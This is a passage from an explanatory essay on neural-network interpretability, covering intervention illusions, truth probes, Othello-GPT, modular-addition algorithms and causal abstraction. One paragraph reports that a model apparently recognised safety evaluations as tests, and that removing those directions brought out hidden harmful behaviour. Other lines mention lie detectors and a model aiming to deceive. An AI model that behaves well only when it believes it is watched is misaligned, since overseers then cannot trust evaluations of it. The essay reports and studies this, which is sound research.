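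An intervention can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a demonstration of this by Makelov and colleagues (2024). As an invented example, suppose two of the numbers in h are c and d. The value of c is 1 on passages about water and −1 on passages about gin, while d is 0 on both. The later layers ignore c. They would respond to d, but d is always 0, so the model's answers about the two liquids depend on some other part of the network.

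An experimenter now tests the diagonal direction, which weights c and d equally. The sum c + d is 1 for water and −1 for gin, so the direction appears to encode the difference between them. To give a water passage the value for gin, the experimenter moves along the diagonal until the sum is −1, which changes (c, d) from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The later layers respond to the new value of d, and the model's answer changes from water to gin. The direction has passed tests of both information and intervention, although the network never used it to distinguish the liquids. Testing c and d separately would show this. Changing c from 1 to −1 has no effect, and copying d from a gin passage changes nothing because d is 0 for both liquids.

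In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this notion of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that seem intuitively right. A direction that the network uses may contain a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part does not refute the explanation. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If this is right, these illusions may be less common than the original work suggested, and splitting a direction is not a reliable way to detect them. But the example with c and d shows that a successful intervention isn't enough to establish what the network normally does.

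Interventions can also miss a state that the network uses. Suppressing W may have no effect if another part of the network carries the same information. Joshi and colleagues recommend matching the claim to the evidence. For example, if editing a direction makes a model refuse a request, this supports the claim that the edit causes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the direction is the model's only mechanism for refusal or that the edit will work on new kinds of request.

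### Testing for beliefs about truth

Unlike W, a state that carries a model's beliefs would have to work for statements on any subject. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Harding's possibility of misrepresentation needs no separate condition, because a state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

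Accuracy requires the state to mark statements correctly when we know the answer and expect the model to know it too. This excludes many of the questions where we would most like to know what a model believes, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. On the settled facts that remain, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

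One early set of probes failed on negated statements, so it wasn't detecting truth in general. Azaria and Mitchell had trained the probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negated versions. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

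Coherence means the marks fit together logically. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a statement should not change its mark. We can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the state should mark exactly one of "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. Burns and colleagues used this idea to build a method for finding truth directions. However, what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so a probe could pass the test by tracking that instead of truth.

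Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and any other subject. Without it, a probe tested on known facts would be poor evidence of what the model believes about anything else. Marks and Tegmark found that the apparent truth direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, which they describe as a pragmatic condition. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it might still have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal state would carry them.

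Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. An experimenter shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state as a belief. But the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. More accurate beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to be truthful, but the two would behave quite differently.

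Newer results suggest that generalisation remains the main difficulty. The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested in 2026 are not quite truth probes, but most of the earlier ones failed in a similar way, by tracking compliance with instructions. One detector failed on Gemma 4 31B for a reason they have not yet identified. A good score is therefore evidence against the rival interpretations that have been tested, but only weak evidence against others.

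### Feature descriptions as biological hypotheses

In biology, researchers can check a description against facts that other scientists have recorded independently. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* for Boltz-1, an open-source network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue.

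Jedryszek and Crook examined 141 SAE features from a middle layer. For each feature, a language model saw four stretches of protein that activated it and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Seventeen features passed, meaning the model was right at least half the time, compared with one time in five for guessing. Separately, the same model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and the researchers turned these descriptions into predictions about a curated protein database. "Active on residues that hold a zinc ion", for instance, is a claim about context as well as about which amino acids activate the feature.

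Proteins often hold zinc with the amino acids cysteine and histidine, so a feature that was active on every cysteine would look like a zinc detector if it were compared across residues of all kinds. Jedryszek and Crook therefore tested each claim about context only among residues of the kind the description named. This is the same idea as testing W on gin instead of tax law.

All 17 claims about amino acids held, but this was an easy test because the language model had been given the residues that activated each feature. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held. One feature was active on nine of the 23 copies of a short sequence found in kinases, a family of enzymes. Histidines that activated the feature were 114 times as likely as histidines in general to come from this sequence. Some of the five failures don't refute their descriptions, because the tests had too little data to detect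 an effect.

A simple rule that used only the amino acids picked the odd one out slightly more often than the language model did (36.3% against 34.3%), and 16 of the 17 features also passed under that rule. The first test had therefore mostly measured whether a feature responded mainly to one amino acid. The features for zinc and for the kinase sequence did not reappear reliably when the SAE's seed changed. Gerasimov and colleagues had found that unstable features in language models mostly follow rare, superficial patterns. Holding zinc is rare but not superficial, so a laboratory that chose only stable features for testing would have discarded some of the best descriptions.

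The study covers one layer of one model, Boltz-1. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that it does not show whether the model uses these features, so it tests what Harding calls information but not what Harding calls use.

### Tests on production models

Researchers have also run interventions on models that the public uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. For each layer they compute

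J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how a small change to the activations h at that layer alters the activations at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. They average over a thousand prompts, then use the model's own final step to convert the effects into scores for words. The direction for "soccer" is the one that, across many contexts, most raises the score for "soccer".

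In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. It chose soccer. When they swapped the activations along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions and left the other activations unchanged, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then tested whether any state associated with the concept would have the same effect as these directions. They recorded the activations for each concept from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and divided them into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the remainder succeeded in 5%. The remainder might still have worked indirectly, by activating the lens directions in later layers, so they also held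 the relevant lens activations at their original values. Swapping the remainder then had no effect.

These results are good evidence of how the model uses a direction, but they don't fully settle what the direction represents. Gurnee and colleagues define each direction by its effect on a word, and swapping soccer for rugby does not show whether a direction stands for the sport or for its name. Anthropic reports that once the "France" direction is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This range of uses is hard to explain if the direction stands only for a word.

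A model may have a concept even when the corresponding lens direction is inactive. In one passage where grammar required an adjective next, Claude correctly continued with "unacceptable", although "adjective" was never among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the same passage. The model used the property both times, but the lens detected it only when the model had to name it. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases.

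During some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. If so, removing the directions for those words should make it behave as it would outside a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing them could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. But the removal may instead have weakened the model's restraint in some other way. An experimenter could check this by removing the same directions in ordinary conversations, where there is no test to recognise, and seeing whether harmful behaviour increases there too.

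## Interpretations that were revised after experiments

Nobody has a complete account of how Claude works, so researchers can't look up whether a label for one of its directions is right. Small networks trained on a board game, arithmetic or simulated planets are easier to check, because researchers know exactly which rules produced the training data. On four such tasks, experiments led researchers to change or reject an interpretation that had looked right. These were all attribution revisions, meaning that people changed what they said about the networks, and no network acquired a better concept as a result.

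The revisions differ in how much of the old claim they keep, as revisions in science do.

| Kind of revision | What happens to the old claim | A scientific term with the same history |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | It stays, with a more accurate description | "Atom", after physicists found electrons and a nucleus |
| Replacement | A different account of the same thing takes its place | "Dephlogisticated air", which became "oxygen" |
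| Splitting | It turns out to cover two different things | "Jade", which covers two minerals |
| Elimination | Researchers withdraw it because nothing fits it | "Vulcan", a planet that does not exist |

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

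In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, with no board or rules included. The move the model predicted as most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization does not explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

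Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, got as few as 1.7% wrong. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as having changed colour. They then counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the adjustment. They concluded that it represented the board, in a form that appeared "nonlinear in an essential way".

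Later work revised only the second half of that conclusion. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested the same network, with the same weights, using a probe that classified discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. A linear probe for black and white was about 75% accurate, while a linear probe for mine and yours reached 99.6%.

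A little algebra shows how the choice of words could matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose the activations carry m and t, and a linear probe looks for colour with the score

um + vt + c

which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have scores that add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have scores that also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by t, which is why it succeeded. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found could therefore come from their own choice of categories.

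*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-measured these probes and compared their accuracy with a floor, the accuracy of someone who knew where the players had put discs but did not work out which ones had changed colour. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below the floor. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 98.6%, covering 92% of the distance from the floor to 100%.

Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler intervention, which gives a disc to the other player by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. It reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the older, more complicated method. The "mine" direction makes a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, whereas a direction for "black" would have to make it black on either turn. Some of the network's components also collected information only from the current player's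 earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network represents discs as "mine" or the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues refined the earlier interpretation. They say that their results do not contradict the earlier work, and both teams hold that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Physicists similarly kept the word "atom" when they stopped calling atoms indivisible. The correction is stricter for a single direction, because a laboratory that had labelled one "black disc on C3" would have been wrong on half the turns.

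Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our own categories onto a network. They imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. In Othello, the linear probe's success is good evidence about the form that later layers can easily read, but anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "mine" and "black".

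### Later tests of the board

The revised interpretation has held up on other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu classified discs as "mine" or "yours" with up to 99.5% accuracy, and a linear probe worked even on a single-layer network (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023). Yuan and Søgaard extended the investigation to seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

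In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of Othello variants, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could alter the network's representation of the board in the other variant almost as well as probes trained on that variant. In another experiment, one network learned ordinary Othello together with a copy in which the names of the squares were scrambled. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03. But after a single rotation, which turns all the directions together without changing the angles between them, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions.

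So the network's code for the board does not depend on the particular names of the moves. The code could still be about text rather than boards, because scrambling the names leaves the statistical pattern of the move lists intact, and a code for that pattern would survive too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the same gap in their example of an imagined language whose texts have the statistics of English.

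Another refinement concerns the vehicles. A linear probe for the whole board needs 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of a square with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and treats them as unconnected. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, returned to Othello-GPT and trained a probe with separate codes for squares and for owners. It computes the score for square s having owner c as

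score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is a list of numbers for the square, f_c is a list for the owner, and B is a table, computed from the activations, that records which square goes with which owner. With 52 numbers for each square and only two for each owner, this probe reached 99% accuracy and had 57.5% as many adjustable numbers as the linear probes. Interventions through it left almost no errors.

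Lee and colleagues also recovered the 192 directions from the new probe's parameters, and they suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. Their description explains why the directions are related to one another, which the older description did not. It does not make the older one false. The two kinds of probe support nearly the same interventions, so the intervention experiments give little reason to say that the network really uses one encoding rather than the other.

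### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't follow a whole game by updating the board after each move, as a person would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that the model instead uses many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One rule is active when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is wrong if B4 already belonged to the other side, but later layers usually correct the result.

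Lin and colleagues also listed the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of these almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm, though they could not rule out an algorithm working alongside the rules.

A commenter on the post objected that the network's many local rules may be what an algorithm looks like when its steps happen at the same time. A program for finding legal moves consists of a few loops, but a processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If we saw only the checks, all at once, we might not notice that a short program had generated them. On this view, the question is whether one short description covers all the network's rules, and finding more local rules would not answer it.

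Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees accurately predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons whose trees mentioned a particular arrangement that makes a move legal. The probability of that move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that arrangement made it legal, compared with 8% where a different arrangement did. These figures exclude the squares nearest the centre. The rules in the trees are therefore part of how the network chooses moves. But the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms are also involved.

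Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and that this became more common towards the end. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the network first works out the board and then uses it to find the moves. Changing the directions that represent the board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network seems to use the board along with some shortcut. When few empty squares are left, nearly all of them may be legal moves, so a crude rule would often be enough.

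The network is also least reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move. (The 0.01% figure counted only whether its most likely move was illegal.) The paper also reports a warning from Keyon Vafa and colleagues that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games does not treat two openings that lead to the same board as the same position. When someone replaces even a small share of that version's moves with other legal ones, it goes on to produce mostly invalid games. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board is well supported for the network trained on random games, but it needs separate evidence for the championship network, despite their shared design and similar names.

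### Clocks and pizzas

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113 and worked out its method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network turns each number into a point on a circle, as a clock does, and adds the numbers by adding their angles. If θₐ and θ_b are the angles for the numbers a and b, it can find the angle of the sum with formulas such as

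cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is largest when c is correct. It does this on several circles, with the numbers advancing at a different speed on each, and adds up the scores. When the team deleted the parts of the activations that belonged to these circles, the network's performance collapsed.

It was natural to think that small networks in general add in this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and found that some of them do not. They called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the Pizza's steps. The network places a and b on a circle as before, but then takes the average of the two points, which lies at

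cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

The average points halfway between the two angles. Doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum, so the score for an answer c is

|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their average is 210°, and doubling this gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

Both methods give the right answer, but the first factor in the Pizza's score depends on how far apart a and b are. For 8 and 6, it is cos 30°, or about 0.87. For 8 and 2, which are opposite each other, it is cos 90°, or 0, because the average of two opposite points is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. A Pizza network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. With a prime modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer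 on another. The Clock's score has no such factor, so Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the two methods even when both gave correct answers. In some networks, the score for the right answer varied with the distance between a and b, which is expected from the Pizza method but not from the Clock.

Which method a network learns depends on how its attention is designed. Attention is the part of a network that sets how much each item in the input contributes at a later step. If attention always gives both numbers the same weight, the network can only average them, and it learns the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention or the network's width, the method switched abruptly from one to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and a few methods used no circle.

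This revision split what had seemed to be a single kind, as happened with jade. People once thought jade was one stone, but in 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that some pieces were a different mineral, which he named jadeite. His discovery did not make earlier claims about the other pieces, now called nephrite, false. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues corrected the assumption that other networks with the same behaviour and a similar design work in the same way as the original network, but they did not show that the original had been misdescribed.

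Zhong and colleagues had tested every possible input and confirmed that the network doubles angles in one step of the Pizza algorithm, but how it did this was still unclear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains that the neurons together approximate an integral, each contributing something like one of the thin strips used to estimate the area under a curve. The paper kept the label "doubles the angle" and added a mechanism, so it refined one of the interpretations produced by the split.

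### Matrices or cosets

A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. Adding hours on a clock is an example. The rearrangements of five cards in a row also form a group, called S₅, which has 120 members. Unlike in addition, the order in which they are combined matters. A network can learn this group by seeing pairs of rearrangements and predicting the result of doing both.

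Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks solve such tasks with a generalised Clock. It assigns each rearrangement a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. (Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, which has nothing to do with whether a state is about something.) If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the network scores a possible answer c by

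trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, ρ(c)⁻¹ cancels the other two matrices, leaving the identity matrix, which does nothing and has the largest possible trace. For a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), twice the Clock's score.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined networks with a single hidden layer that had learned S₅ and S₆, the rearrangements of five and six cards. They concluded instead that the networks sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five cards fall into five cosets of 24, according to where the last card ends up.

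To see how sorting can replace multiplying, suppose rearrangement b moves the last card to position 3, and rearrangement a then moves the card in position 3 to position 1, so together they move the last card to position 1. A neuron could detect this by assigning one number to b, based on where it sends the last card, and another to a, based on which position it moves to position 1, and then subtracting. The difference is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement puts the last card in position 1. Enough neurons like this, for different cards and positions, can identify the combined rearrangement without any neuron multiplying matrices.

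The mathematics makes it easy for even careful researchers to mistake one of these methods for the other. Anything that depends only on where the last card goes can take five values, and we can always write it as a constant plus a combination of entries from one particular representation, whose matrices are four by four. If a network used only cosets, its activations would therefore match the entries of representation matrices very closely. Both the matrix account and the coset account predicted a good match, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

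Stander and colleagues conclude from this that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data". They regarded their own account as only a theory until they had tested it by intervening on the network. They also note that they had unusual advantages, since mathematicians have studied these groups thoroughly and the correct output is always known.

The coset account was proposed as a replacement for the matrix account, much as Lavoisier's oxygen replaced Priestley's dephlogisticated air. But Lavoisier could leave phlogiston out of chemistry altogether, while much of a coset description of these networks can be translated back into matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, therefore tried to combine the two accounts and added structure that both had missed.

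They also tested whether each interpretation could be used to prove a network's accuracy without trying every pair of inputs (S₅ has 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs). This test is stricter than checking for a good fit, because if an interpretation omits something important, the proof has to allow for the worst the omitted part could do, and the guarantee becomes useless. The combined account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks trained on S₅. The earlier accounts by themselves gave no useful guarantee. The matrix account and its rival had therefore been incomplete rather than simply false. Over half of the networks still lacked a guarantee that strong, so the combined account is probably incomplete too.

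Cosets also turned out to be useful for ordinary modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one method, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, for instance, a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, so if both remainders are 2, the number is 2. A prime modulus such as 59 has no exact divisions of this kind, but networks can use approximate ones. In a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a neuron that is strongly active for one number is also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because its activity repeats about every 3.93 steps. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to several evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is a candidate for every group.

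A Clock network showed the same pattern. Clock and Pizza still differ in how their scores depend on the distance between a and b, so the distinction remains. But whether they are one algorithm or two now depends on how much detail we want "algorithm" to cover, just as a jeweller may find the word "jade" useful when a geologist does not.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the other cases something like the first interpretation survived, but *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) found evidence against the interpretation that a network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, or something equivalent. Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same general type as a language model to predict the positions of planets, and it predicted them accurately. Newton's law explains why planets move as they do, and accurate predictions are what usually lead people to claim that a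 network has learned such a law, so the claim needed testing even if nobody had published it.

Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The future of the system depends on the masses and on the relative positions and velocities. If the network had organised its predictions around these quantities, it should fall back on them when it learns a new task from limited data. Vafa and colleagues call their test for such tendencies an inductive bias probe, and it showed only a weak tendency towards Newtonian mechanics.

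Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance divides the force by four in every solar system. The network's predicted forces implied "a nonsensical law of gravitation", and the law differed between parts of the data. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different situations.

The claim that "this network has learned Newton's law" may therefore have to be dropped. The nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier correctly predicted the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it did not exist, and general relativity later explained the irregularity. As with the network, a hypothesis that fitted some behaviour well failed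 when people looked for what it proposed.

The search was less direct in the network's case because the force predictions came from a fine-tuned copy with changed weights. They are evidence about the original network only to the extent that the copy drew on what the original had already learned. Vafa and colleagues' probe also tested only for a description of orbits in Newton's quantities. The linear probes on Othello-GPT had failed because they tested whether pieces were black or white, while the network represented them as "mine" or "yours". A network that fails a test for Newton's quantities might likewise have a compact description of orbits in other terms.

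Johannes Kepler had such a description before Newton was born. A planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and three of its positions determine the ellipse. Someone who knows the ellipse and how the planet's speed varies along it can predict where the planet will be without knowing anything about forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows this up by examining why the original network failed and what would make a similar one succeed.

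One reason was that the original network received each position as a separate symbol, so before training, the symbols for neighbouring points were as unrelated as those for distant ones. *From Kepler to Newton* identifies three assumptions that the network lacked: that nearby positions are similar, that small errors should not build up from one prediction to the next, and that the next position depends only on the recent past. With the first two in place, networks that received a long stretch of the orbit learned Kepler's method, fitting ellipses to the path. When the third was added by limiting networks to the last few positions, they developed states corresponding to Newtonian forces.

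The effect of the shorter stretch makes sense. If a network knows only a planet's present position x₀ and its previous position x₋₁, each separated by a short time Δt, then the next position is approximately

x₁ = 2x₀ − x₋₁ + a(Δt)²

where a is the planet's acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The bend in the path has to come from a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. There is too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse reliably, so some equivalent of the force is the obvious thing to compute.

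*From Kepler to Newton* trained new networks under new conditions, so Vafa and colleagues' original network still shows no sign of having learned Newton's law. No network switched from Kepler's method to Newton's, as astronomers did in the seventeenth century. The Keplerian and Newtonian networks are separate, and what each has learned needs its own attribution, even where both predict the same orbit.

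## When several interpretations fit the same network

Interpretations based on matrices and on cosets both matched the activations of the networks that combined rearrangements, so researchers used interventions to compare them. But rival interpretations can also imply the same result for every intervention tried so far. This may be only underdetermination, which further facts could resolve, or it may be indeterminacy, where no fact would settle which interpretation is right.

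### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and computes

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. We read an output above 0.5 as "true" and any other output as "false".

| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
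| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

This is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one bit is on. The second hidden number, h₂, shows whether both bits are on, but h₁ has two plausible readings. It might stand for how many bits are on, in which case the network subtracts 2 from the count when both are on. Or it might stand for whether at least one bit is on, with 1 and 2 both meaning "yes". The network would then output "true" when at least one bit is on but not both.

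To test these readings, we can record h₁ on one input and put it into the network's run on another input, leaving h₂ alone.

| Source of h₁ | Put into the run on 00, 01 or 10 | Put into the run on 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 (h₁ = 0) | 0, false | −2, false |
| 01 or 10 (h₁ = 1) | 1, true | −1, false |
| 11 (h₁ = 2) | 2, true | 0, false |

Both readings correctly predict "true" or "false" for all 16 pairs of inputs, so if only the final answer counts as behaviour, no swap of h₁ can distinguish them.

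The raw output does distinguish the "at least one" reading from the "how many" reading. On input 11, h₁ is 2. If we put that value into the run on 01, where h₁ is normally 1, the "at least one" reading predicts that the output will stay at 1, because at least one bit is on in both inputs. In fact the output becomes 2, as the "how many" reading predicts. Whether this difference matters depends on what the output is connected to. A lamp that lights above 0.5 would behave the same either way, but a layer that did arithmetic with the output would not.

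### Causal abstraction

Replacing part of one run with its value from another is called an interchange intervention. It is the usual test for causal abstraction, a theory of when a detailed system carries out a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it takes for a brain or a network to implement a computation. Their basic condition is

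τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the detailed system (here, the network), H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on L. ω(i) is the matching intervention on H, "Run" gives the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation means that, for every intervention the translation covers, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

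A variable in the algorithm rarely has its own neurons in a trained network. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that describes the same activations in new coordinates, and make their swaps in those coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. No group of neurons corresponded to "the first pair matches", but a rotation of the activations revealed a variable that did.

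Alignment maps allow a second interpretation of the small network. The quantity u = h₁ − h₂ is 1 when at least one bit is on and 0 otherwise. The output, h₁ − 2h₂, equals u − h₂, so in the coordinates u and h₂ the network takes "at least one" and subtracts "both". This algorithm correctly predicts even the raw output after every swap of u or h₂. The counting algorithm does equally well in the original coordinates, for swaps of h₁ or h₂. Two different algorithms are therefore exact abstractions of the same weights.

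### How many interpretations a small network can have

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for rival interpretations of the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on exclusive-or and searched it in two ways.

In one search, researchers started from the network and listed its circuits, the parts that connect its inputs to its output. They ran each circuit as if it were the whole network and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in those 85 circuits with logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or over 45,000 in total.

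In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms that build exclusive-or out of simpler gates, and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, which included both algorithms and several locations for each.

Larger networks had more interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues could not list all the circuits of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

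Some of the rival interpretations from the first search would probably fail further tests. In another of Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or networks, one neuron is on unless both bits are on, and a second is on only when neither bit is. A later neuron that receives both can be labelled "either of them is on" or just "the first is on". The labels agree on every input because the second neuron is never on without the first. An experimenter could force the second on and the first off to see which label fits, but the search checked only combinations that occur naturally. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed every interchange intervention. Even so, exclusive-or has only four inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong interpretation. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they think somebody would have to show why the problem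 should disappear in larger networks.

### Fitting an algorithm to almost any network

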